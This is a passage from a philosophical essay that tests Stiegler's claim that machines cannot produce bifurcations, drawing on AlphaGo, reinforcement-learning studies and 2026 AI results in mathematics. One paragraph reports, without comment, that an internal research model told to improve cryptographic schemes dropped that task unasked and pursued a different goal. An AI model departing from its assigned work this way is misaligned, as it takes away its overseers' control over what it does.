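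The Shanghai lecture opens with the postulate that all noetic intelligence is artificial. Stiegler isn't troubled by machines that outperform people. He asks why anyone would bother to make a car, or a bow and arrow, that was no faster than a human being. On page 314 of the *Nanjing Lectures*, he says there can be no objection in principle to augmenting noetic life artificially, as people have done for millennia, provided that it restores people's knowledge instead of taking it away.

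His position therefore combines three statements:

1. Thinking never takes place in a brain alone. It takes place in a circuit of living people, techniques, recorded memory and institutions.
2. New techniques keep entering this circuit, and they change what thinking is.
3. No calculation can ever supply the improbable step.

The first two statements don't imply the third. If writing could become part of thinking, Stiegler has to explain why a calculating machine couldn't also become part of it and sometimes supply the new idea. Saying that a machine can't think by itself doesn't explain this, because according to the first statement a brain can't either.

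Stiegler offers two answers. On pages 312 and 313 he rejects "strong artificial intelligence", the view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and says that the living human being can never be eliminated from the arrangement. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the new idea always comes from the human being, just as a band may be unable to play without a drummer who never writes a tune.

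The other answer, on page 338, is that techniques condition thought without determining it. This is true of a saxophone, which makes certain solos possible but doesn't choose among them. But a program that generates thousands of phrases and keeps a few does choose, in some sense, and the dispute is about whether its choices can ever be new.

Stiegler's description of thinking only weakly supports his claim that it escapes calculation. Intermittence doesn't rule out machines, since a machine could also produce something exceptional only rarely. The noetic necromass may even count against him, because companies train language models on as much of it as they can get. Ross's readers do suggest one difference. Companies that all collect nearly everything will end up with much the same library, whereas Nora's few thousand books are a selection particular to her. This might help explain why different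 models write alike, but a company could also train a model on a narrow and unusual selection. The requirement that others take up an idea does not restrict where the idea comes from.

That leaves desire and mortality. A machine that wants nothing and has nothing to lose is different from Nora, and the biological argument about organisms that have to maintain themselves relies on a similar contrast. Desire explains why someone keeps looking and why the result matters to them, but it doesn't show that something without desires couldn't have found the same thing, just as a metal detector can find coins without wanting them.

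Stiegler could reply that somebody set the detector to find metal, whereas a person who desires something can change their mind about what is worth finding. This is the best version of his case, but it only concerns the choice of aims. A person might choose the aim and a machine might still take the improbable step toward it.

### Vanvlasselaer's objection

Miguel Vanvlasselaer, who is broadly sympathetic to Stiegler, came to a similar doubt through different reasoning in his 2025 master's thesis, *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique*. In section 4.5, he switches to the first person to signal a less settled opinion and says he can't see what the argument is based on. He asks where bifurcations come from if algorithms only make things more predictable while living beings create bifurcations.

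Vanvlasselaer supposes that, for Stiegler, human thought escapes calculation because it is conscious. He then turns to functionalism, which he considers the most solid and most widely accepted theory of consciousness and describes as the view that consciousness emerges from the brain's many complicated connections, whatever they are made of. He argues that artificial neural networks are approaching the brain's complexity, and that only a dualist, who separates mind from body, can be sure they will never be conscious. If we can't rule out that they are conscious, he reasons, we can't rule out that they produce bifurcations. And if bifurcations come from error, these systems already make plenty of errors. He concludes that Stiegler's argument may hold for classical algorithms, in which programmers write the rules, but is weak and probably wrong for neural networks. He suggests that "disruption",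 Stiegler's word for technical change that outruns a society's ability to respond, has now overtaken Stiegler's own argument.

Vanvlasselaer's question about where bifurcations come from is a good one, but his answer has several problems. Functionalists usually define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn, so a large number of connections isn't enough. Some people who aren't dualists also deny that computers can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle, for example, held that consciousness is a biological process like digestion, and that simulating it no more produces consciousness than simulating digestion digests a pizza. The contrast between classical algorithms and neural networks is also less sharp than Vanvlasselaer's argument requires. Nobody writes the numbers in a neural network by hand, but a computer running the network still follows formal rules, and Stiegler's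 idea of calculation includes statistics. A consistent functionalist would say that any program with the right organization could be conscious, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The larger difficulty is that Stiegler doesn't clearly trace bifurcations to consciousness. He says in Shanghai that noetic intelligence has access to consciousness in principle. But on page 338 of the *Nanjing Lectures* he describes consciousness as a result of tertiary retention, memory stored in objects, so it can hardly be the original source. On page 293 he offers a different source, which he takes from Simondon. A supersaturated solution contains more dissolved material than it can stably hold, so a tiny disturbance can make crystals spread through it, as when someone clicks the metal disc in a reusable hand warmer. Stiegler thinks that the tools, records and precepts of earlier generations build up a comparable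 tension, because bodies, techniques and institutions are always out of step with one another, and that a new idea releases some of it. He says the potentials built up this way are incalculable "precisely because they change the rules of calculation".

This partly answers Vanvlasselaer's question, and it means that nobody has to settle whether machines are conscious before asking whether they can produce a bifurcation. But it also makes excluding machines harder to defend. If the potential for new ideas lies partly in what earlier generations recorded, a machine trained on those records has access to some of that potential. Stiegler would have to show that calculation can't release it. Saying that the result would change the rules of calculation only describes what he thinks calculation can't do.

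### Ross and the idiotext

In a memorial lecture on 5 August 2023, the third anniversary of Stiegler's death, Ross asked how Stiegler's early work bears on ChatGPT. Ross set out three views. The philosopher Catherine Malabou had changed her mind and now saw "a creative dimension" in machine learning, for example in new ways of playing Go. Yuk Hui thought that recursive machines such as ChatGPT had crossed a threshold. Anne Alombert and Giuseppe Longo held that computers still "do not learn or invent". They said ChatGPT can answer the same request in two different ways only because its programmers included a randomizer.

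Ross sides with Alombert and Longo, and supports them with the idiotext, a concept Stiegler had worked on since at least 1995. An idiotext is "a memory that is written at the same time that it is read". When Nora plays a record for the second time, she hears the same sound but experiences it differently, because the first hearing changed her memories. Sometimes a note that meant nothing to her the first time turns out to be the one she had been waiting for, though she couldn't have said so beforehand. Ross calls this return of meaning "recurrence". A language is also an idiotext, because every use of it depends on its past and slightly changes the language. Two people in conversation are therefore modifying both their own memories and the language they share. Ross thinks recurrence has "very little, if not nothing" to do with recursion in a machine, which receives data in a format it has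 been programmed to handle.

The contrast between two hearings of a record and two runs of ChatGPT is unfair because Nora's memory changed between the hearings. A program can have a memory too. It could store a number m, starting at 0, and whenever someone enters a number x, print x + m and store the result as the new m. If someone enters 3 twice, the program prints 3 and then 6, without any randomness. So responding differently to a repeated experience doesn't show that people do more than calculate.

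Ross's definition does identify a real feature of most language models, however. The numbers in the network usually stay fixed after training. The model can use the text of the conversation, and perhaps notes from earlier ones, but reading a question doesn't change what it learned in training. Nora's learning and remembering aren't separated like this. But the separation is a design choice, not a limit on calculation. The streaming service updates Nora's profile with every song, so it writes its memory as it reads it, yet nobody would call the service a thinker.

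Ross would agree, because for him the idiotext also involves expectation and desire. A meeting between two people can change what they want, and occasionally what a whole society wants. The service's memory changes all the time, but its aim stays the same. So the argument again depends on the choice of aims. The idiotext gives a richer account of how people change their aims, but it doesn't prove that a calculation could never surprise them.

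### Alombert on results and operations

Alombert objected in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025) that phrases such as "machine learning" and "conversational agent" imply that devices have mental abilities. She published two books the same year, *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* and *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity"), and discusses the second with two interviewers in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026).

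She fully accepts Stiegler's premise, saying that intelligence has been artificial from knapped flints to ChatGPT. She concludes that comparing human and machine intelligence is a mistake, because neither exists separately. Asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She thinks we should ask what the machines do to people instead. The stupidity in her title is a collective loss of meaning, which she fears will follow if machines flood the world with bland text and images.

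This resolves the tension by giving up the comparison that the strong claim depends on. If it makes no sense to call an algorithm intelligent, then denying that it is intelligent makes no sense either. But Alombert also repeats the strong claim when she says that human beings are distinctive in their ability to break with automatic behaviour and create something improbable, through acts of interpretation and decision that can't be automated.

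She supports it with an example from Simondon. A pocket calculator and a person may get the same answer to a sum, but the calculator works electronically in binary, so the same result doesn't imply the same operation. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a fluent answer that a machine thinks as people do, but it doesn't show that the machine's results can't be new. In the same conversation, Alombert says that cultures develop through singular bifurcations, such as a new style of painting, a new theorem or a new way of playing football. A theorem can send mathematics in a new direction whatever operation produced it.

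Another of her examples is a man who, after a nightmare or one quarrel too many with his boss, stays home from work one morning and perhaps changes his life. She says we can use statistics to predict that 99 people in 100 will go to work, but not that this man won't. That is true, but physicists can't predict which caesium atom will decay next either. The man's morning is different because of what he does with it afterwards and what other people make of that.

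### A test or a definition?

Suppose a journal receives two anonymous papers, each proposing a new idea, and a machine wrote one of them. If the editor has to know which one before deciding whether either contains a bifurcation, then "machines can't produce bifurcations" is true by definition. It is fine to define noesis as something that only living people do, but that definition gives no reason to expect that a society relying on machines would run short of new theorems, treatments or songs. Stiegler wanted to warn of that loss, and to support the warning, his claim has to be about results.

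Stiegler's descriptions of bifurcation suggest four signs that anyone can look for in a result without knowing who or what produced it, although he never set out a test.

1. It was unexpected on prior evidence. This comes from his description of the improbable as what nobody could deduce from the earlier states of a system. One can check it by asking well-informed people beforehand how likely such a result is. The question has to be about a kind of result and not its exact form, or every lottery draw would pass.

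2. It isn't a recombination that experts would have listed. This comes from his remark that bifurcations change the rules of calculation. Experts have to write the list before they see the result, because almost anything looks like a combination of familiar parts afterwards. In the case of Mercury's orbit, astronomers considered a belt of dust and a tiny change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, as well as the planet that nobody found. Nobody listed curved spacetime.

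3. A community takes it up. This is transindividuation. Other people have to use the result, teach it or change their own practice because of it. The verdict can come late. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists took little notice of it until 1900.

4. It opens further work. Stiegler says that bifurcations open new branches, and that it may take generations to realize the dreams they start. A more accurate table of logarithms would have found many users in 1850 without raising any new questions. Mendel's work led to questions that nobody had been able to ask before.

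The marks also apply outside science. In 1968 Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards, while most of his rivals were refining a face-down technique. Within about a decade his method was standard among the best jumpers.

A result can have some of the marks and not others. Mathematicians may believe a theorem for a century and still be astonished by how it is proved, in which case the first mark belongs to the method. Anyone who uses a machine's result against Stiegler must also find out what the people involved contributed. If a person had the unexpected idea and a computer checked the details, the result is not evidence against the strong claim.

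Stiegler's followers might dislike this exercise. Vanvlasselaer complains that universities rate researchers by the h-index, a number based on how often others cite their papers, and argues that such constant evaluation both feeds on distrust and adds to it. This is a good reason not to measure the third mark by counting citations. People who know the field should instead look at what others did with the result.

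Stiegler might object that even if a machine produces a result, living people take it up and develop it, so the thinking is theirs. But the same applies to Mendel, who died in 1884, sixteen years before other biologists took up his work. If his paper already contained something exceptional while it sat unread, a machine's result could too. If it became exceptional only in 1900, then no single person can produce a bifurcation alone, and a machine's inability to do so doesn't distinguish it from Mendel.

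## Can a calculation produce something new?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He said that machines often surprised him. He thought people dismissed this because they assumed that a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences at once, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from a seed planted by a teacher.

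Stiegler's strong claim, read as a claim about results, is close to Lovelace's remark. Two later theorems seem to support them both.

### Two inequalities

Suppose a speed camera takes a blurred photograph of a number plate, and the police run it through a program that sharpens it. Call the plate W, the photograph X and the sharpened picture Y. The data processing inequality, a standard result in Shannon's theory, limits what the program can achieve:

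I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Here I is mutual information, the same quantity used earlier for the four towns and their dishes. I(X;W) is the number of bits by which seeing the photograph reduces our uncertainty about the plate. The inequality means that the sharpened picture can't reveal more about the plate than the photograph did. The program made Y from X alone, so having both pictures tells us no more about W than having X. Therefore I(X;W) = I(Y;W) + I(X;W | Y), where the last term is what the photograph would still reveal to someone who already had the sharpened picture. That term can't be negative, so I(Y;W) can't be larger than I(X;W).

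The second inequality uses Kolmogorov's measure K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1)

Suppose a program f processes data x without any randomness and outputs f(x). We can print f(x) by joining the shortest program for x to the shortest description of f, with a fixed amount of connecting code that doesn't depend on x or f. If we measure the information in an output by the length of the shortest program that prints it, a deterministic calculation can therefore add little more than the length of its own program. A few hundred characters of code can print the first billion digits of π, so by this measure the digits contain hardly any information.

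If these were good measures of novelty, Lovelace would have been right, but the same claim would also be true of people. The first inequality holds for any process that turns X into Y, whether in a computer or a brain, so a detective who has only the photograph is under the same limit as the software. The detective can escape it by going to look at the car, and a computer can escape it with a second camera. The second inequality doesn't cover programs that use randomness. A thousand coin tosses will almost certainly add about a thousand bits, but bits of this kind are easy to get and aren't knowledge.

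### What a number already contains

The number 8,051 is the product of only one pair of primes, 83 and 97. It completely determines these factors, but most people would need a while to find them. Scientific American recounts that in 1991 RSA Security published a list of much longer products as a challenge. The security of the company's encryption depended on how hard such numbers are to factor. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number called RSA-260. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) gives the larger of its two factors in full. PostQuantum.com, in "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (September 2026), reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored the 896-bit number on the list. As far as anyone knows, nobody had its factors before.

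Weis's calculation produced almost nothing by Kolmogorov's measure. Let N be the 896-bit number and p its smaller factor. A very short program can find p by trying every number in turn until one divides N, so K(p) is at most K(N) plus a small constant. That program might have to try up to 2⁴⁴⁸ numbers, about 7 × 10¹³⁴, but Kolmogorov's measure depends only on a program's length, not its running time.

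Before Lu had explained his method, Scientific American guessed that he had tried primes at random until one worked. There are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, so this would never have succeeded. Fast methods build on writing a number as the difference of two squares. For example, 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). For a large N, the methods search for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, which often reveals a factor. According to *New RSA number factored*, an 862-bit number is about as hard to break as a 74-bit secret key, which takes roughly 2⁷⁴ steps, or 2 × 10²², and is feasible.

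Stiegler would probably be unimpressed by the factors. They lack the first two of the four signs of a bifurcation, since everyone knew that there were two primes and what finding them would involve. But the example refutes one argument for the strong claim, which is that a calculation adds nothing because its result was already implied. As Turing pointed out about consequences, a result can be implied long before a thinker with limited time knows it, and calculation can make it known.

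### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information in a way that accounts for limited computing time. One of their puzzles is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules and the training method can be described briefly, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained program contains very little information. Yet it plays better than any human, and what it learned takes megabytes to store.

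Their definition starts with an observer who can run programs for at most T steps. The observer wants to describe some data X as briefly as possible, using a program P that assigns probabilities to the data. The total cost in bits is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program, E means the average, and log₂ 1/P(X) is the surprise that remains once the observer has the program. Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost. Its length is the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that this observer can extract from them. The remaining surprise is their time-bounded entropy, which is whatever looks random to the observer.

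A calculation can increase either quantity. Computers often produce "random" numbers by using a fixed rule to stretch a short secret seed, say 256 bits, into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits. If such generators can be secure, as cryptographers believe, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy to an observer with realistic computing power. Finzi and colleagues prove that it has almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn.

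They also ran an experiment with rows of 64 black or white cells. At each step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour, so the pattern shifts along the row, and the models learned this quickly. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated, but its results looked random to the models, and they made no progress. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide, and the models kept learning more about these as training continued. The three rules are almost the same length, but they differed in how much they gave the models to learn.

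Finzi and colleagues also question the idea that a model trained to predict data can only learn what went into producing that data. They borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a murder mystery, the author can choose the murderer first and then plant clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name in the last chapter has to solve the crime. The researchers tested a small version of this with sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol determined the odds of the next. They showed a model some of the odds and hid the rest. The program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything, but the model learned to infer the missing odds from the symbols it had seen so far.

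This is relevant to Stiegler's first premise, that calculation works on probabilities drawn from the past. A language model can fit that description and still learn skills that its sources didn't use to write the text. But epiplexity counts all structure, useful or not, and it depends on the observer. When Finzi and colleagues gave a model enough computing power to apply rule 54 step by step, it no longer needed to learn about the travelling shapes, and the measured epiplexity fell.

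Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, also define novelty relative to an observer, but for a system that keeps producing things. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's T-th product after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for any t and any T after it, there is a later product T′ that is harder to predict:

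E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier products always helps, so that for t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. A television showing static isn't novel in this sense because, once the observer knows that it is static, later images are no more surprising than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but they aren't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

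Stiegler's account of bifurcation resembles Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, since a bifurcation must be unexpected and other people must then be able to build on it. But the definition doesn't exclude computers. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It kept producing new abilities for about a month before it levelled off. Hughes and colleagues thought in 2024 that the large models of the time weren't yet open-ended. They also let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, so someone outside the system still determines what counts as interesting.

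### Longo's hurricane

Giuseppe Longo, whose work on anti-entropy Stiegler borrowed, argues that language models produce nothing new in this richer sense. He makes this argument in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (December 2025), edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux. He and Alombert had already attributed ChatGPT's varied answers to a randomizer. In the chapter, he adds that developers made such models choose at random among the most likely words to create an illusion of creativity.

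Longo grants that the results can be unpredictable, but so are the shapes of hurricanes and clouds. He thinks people find meaning in generated text much as they sometimes see an aunt's profile in a cloud, and that any sense the text has comes from the people who wrote the original sentences. He contrasts this with a jazz singer who risks a new variation in front of an audience, and with the decision to look at the planets from the position of the Sun, which no one could have deduced from the data. He thinks methods based on probability and optimization pull toward the average, or a kind of mechanized common sense.

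Stiegler is right that randomness isn't creativity, but a model without randomness can still produce something new. It would give the same proof each time someone asked for it, and so might the mathematician who discovered it. Whether the proof is new depends on what people had proved before. A long text made of likely words also doesn't have to be average. If each word carries 1.74 bits of surprise, as in the earlier example, a particular answer of 500 words has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶². The ideas in it may still be commonplace, and testing that requires comparing human and generated writing.

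The comparison with a cloud suits text that nobody checks. But suppose a model writes a thousand programs to do a job, and a computer tests them and discards the 999 that fail. The remaining program works whether or not anyone sees a meaning in it. As with the robot and the coconut, Longo would have to show that selection by a test is too weak to do what selection by survival does.

Longo, following a 2023 paper by Reinhard Oldenburg, says that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction, because these require connections over paths too long for current methods. In such a proof, one assumes the opposite of what one wants to prove and derives something impossible. Computers have done this since 1965, when John Alan Robinson published resolution, a method that proves a statement by refuting its denial. Language models now write proofs by contradiction routinely, and in 2026 they solved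 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A model that writes out its steps can also use each one as a starting point for the next, so the length of a path matters less than Longo supposes.

Stiegler's example of the Sun is harder to dismiss, because Copernicus changed the point of view and not just the answer. Researchers could test his claim by training a model only on texts written before such a change and seeing whether it ever proposed the new view.

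### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played at that stage of a game. Commentators at first wondered whether the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. David Silver, who led the project, checked the program's calculations and found that it had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

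AlphaGo had three parts, which Silver and his colleagues described in *Nature* that year. One neural network proposed moves. It had learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict what a strong player would do next. A second network estimated who was likely to win from a given position. A search program combined the two by playing out possible continuations, always exploring the move a with the highest score:

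score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the continuations tried after move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the probability from the first network, c is a constant, N is the total number of continuations tried so far, and n(a) is the number that began with a. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that have a high P(a) or that the search has rarely tried. After the search, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

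Suppose there are only two legal moves, a usual one and an odd one (the numbers here are invented). The first network gives the usual move a probability of 0.9999 and the odd move 0.0001. Continuations after the usual move average 0.02, those after the odd move would average 0.10, and an untried move counts as 0. If c is 5, the search tries only the usual move for about the first 15,000 continuations. By then the odd move's bonus is large enough that the search tries it. The result is good, so the search keeps returning to it, and after about 30,000 continuations in total it has explored the odd move more often than the usual one.

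Something like this happened with move 37. Stiegler's argument requires that calculation favour the probable, but AlphaGo chose this move because its calculations showed that it was likely to win, even though another calculation had rated it very improbable. A move is probable or improbable only relative to some prediction. AlphaGo had a prediction of human play and an independent estimate of who would win, so it could choose a move that people were unlikely to play if the move improved its estimated chance of winning. Nora's streaming service has no such independent estimate, because it rates a song by predicting whether she will play it to the end.

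The same design can also miss strong moves. In the fourth game, Lee made a move that AlphaGo had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, too. Its search had neglected the move, and AlphaGo lost the game.

Move 37 has the first sign of a bifurcation, and arguably the second. Professionals also studied AlphaGo's games and adopted some of its ideas. Stiegler could reply that the rules of Go already defined winning, so the program didn't change any aims. Hughes and colleagues similarly say that this kind of self-play can't by itself discover new science, which needs insights from many fields. Both points are fair, and they limit what the example shows about aims and scope, but the move was still new.

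### Does training take a model beyond where it started?

Language models also generate candidate answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those that pass a test. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

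Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

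Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. The average success rate rises from 6% to 40% for a single attempt, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% for 256 attempts. This kind of loss is the closest laboratory parallel to Stiegler's fear, since training on what succeeds has removed a rare success. Yue and colleagues also found that training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

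One objection is that a base model may guess the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that this happens frequently, and that the trained model compares better when only sound reasoning counts. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand 25 very hard questions that the base model got right on a test of school mathematics. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so guessing can't explain all of the base model's correct answers.

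A team at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and reported that it solved tasks the base model failed however many attempts it was given. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then compared the NVIDIA models with their base model, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. NVIDIA's second version solved 48 questions that the base model could not, but failed 175 that the base model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, the trained model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested.

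The base model gives every token some probability above zero, so it could eventually write any finite text, including any proof. "Beyond the base model" therefore has to mean beyond what it would produce in a practical number of attempts. Calling a solution "already in" the model because its probability isn't zero repeats the mistake about prime factors. Yue and colleagues' finding is more substantial than that, because 128 attempts is a practical number.

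Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, p, the chance of success per attempt, is probably around 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More practice can't raise pass@256 for that problem, but it can narrow the model's habits and make it fail at other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised pass@1 on two tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. A related method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition, a gain of only three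 problems out of 30.

Learning from failure is difficult because the common method scores each attempt against the average of its group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt in a group fails, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues avoid this by penalizing failed attempts directly, which shifts probability toward approaches the model hasn't tried. Cai and colleagues supply a few worked solutions from a teacher, and report that pass@256 rises by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. This shows the limit can move, but some of the new ideas came from the teacher. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result that a family of these methods can't make progress if the base model never succeeds.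 AlphaZero didn't have this problem because even a beginner wins some games when it plays against itself.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reconcile much of the evidence with an experiment in which they controlled all the training data. They trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. But when they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points on longer problems. Training on much harder problems helped less. So reinforcement learning did extend the range of problems the models could solve, provided that they trained on problems they could already solve occasionally.

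The argument about whether a model's skills are new or were already in it is partly about arithmetic. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the proof in 36% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving the parts like this creates abilities that the base model lacked. But combining parts is sometimes a skill of its own. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five subproblems only if they had first seen examples with two.

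Results are also mixed for problems that need a new strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved familiar mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where the usual approach wouldn't work. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models were trained on families of programming problems that they had never solved in many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward, their scores suddenly rose to nearly perfect. Most of this evidence comes from small models and from problems whose answers people already knew, so it is better evidence about one training method than about what calculation can do in principle.

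A later paper, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), examined where in a solution the improvement comes from. On a set of competition problems, a base model solved 10% on one attempt and a trained version solved 19.3%. In the experiment, the base model wrote the solutions, but the trained model chose the next token whenever the two disagreed about which was most likely. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens, yet the score rose to 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" accounted for about a third of the full gain. Shifting the base model towards its own most probable solutions brought no gain on these problems. Using the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, reached only 14.7%. The mixed system also solved more problems than the trained model when both had 256 attempts, 67.5% against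 61.4%. A small number of departures from the base model's most probable tokens helped most, and the trained model had learned where to make them through calculation.

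## What have trained models discovered?

In the autumn of 2026, trained models settled several open questions in mathematics. These results are the hardest test so far of Stiegler's strong claim, that no calculation can produce the exceptional. They differ a lot in how much of the work people did and in whether the answer came from a new idea or from a long search with known tools.

### An answer to a different question

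3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −8, −3, 2, 4 and 11 does, because −8, −3 and 11 add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and decades of work had produced only minor improvements. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two towns on a map, and its textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps for n towns. Researchers came to suspect that no algorithm could lower either exponent at all. They stated these suspicions as formal hypotheses and used them to argue that many other problems were hard too.

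Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that it solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. The saving is useless in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the new method for 3SUM would be about 1% faster on a list of a million numbers, and twice as fast only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶. But the hypotheses ruled out any saving of this kind, however small.

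The method is easiest to see with matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying a matrix with N rows and D columns by one with D rows and N columns gives a matrix of N² entries, each of which takes D multiplications to compute. Suppose D is 100, N is enormous, and we want only a tenth of the entries. Computing those one at a time takes about 10N² operations. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes all the entries in slightly more than N² operations, including the nine tenths we don't need. Claude's idea was to skip the steps that serve only unwanted entries, which reduces the total to about 0.75N². Other researchers had already proved that a fast method for a problem of this type would speed up 3SUM and shortest paths, and had offered this as evidence that no such method existed.

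An Anthropic employee had told an internal research Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic schemes whose security depended on a similar problem being hard. Without being asked, the model instead developed an algorithm that makes the problem easier. It wrote 16 million tokens, very roughly 12 million words, with no human input. Anthropic then showed the algorithm in confidence to Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, who simplified it, strengthened it and wrote the paper. An internal model later checked the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

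Few experts expected the result. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains notes that one of the blog's writers drafted two years earlier but never posted. The notes describe both hypotheses as widely believed, and the writer thought both were true.

The approach was less surprising than the result. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had told students how one might refute them. One student, Shyan Akmal, tried the approach with several algebraic identities and wrote up the unsuccessful attempts in 2023. Claude's contribution was to find an identity that made the approach work. Arnold Schönhage had published that identity in 1981, and Coppersmith's algorithm already used it. Vassilevska Williams has since argued that, given Akmal's notes and Coppersmith's paper, two prompts to a public model would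 have been enough to get the result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion. A standard formula for estimating how many there are is wrong by only about 1,700. Bernhard Riemann explained in 1859 how such errors depend on the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

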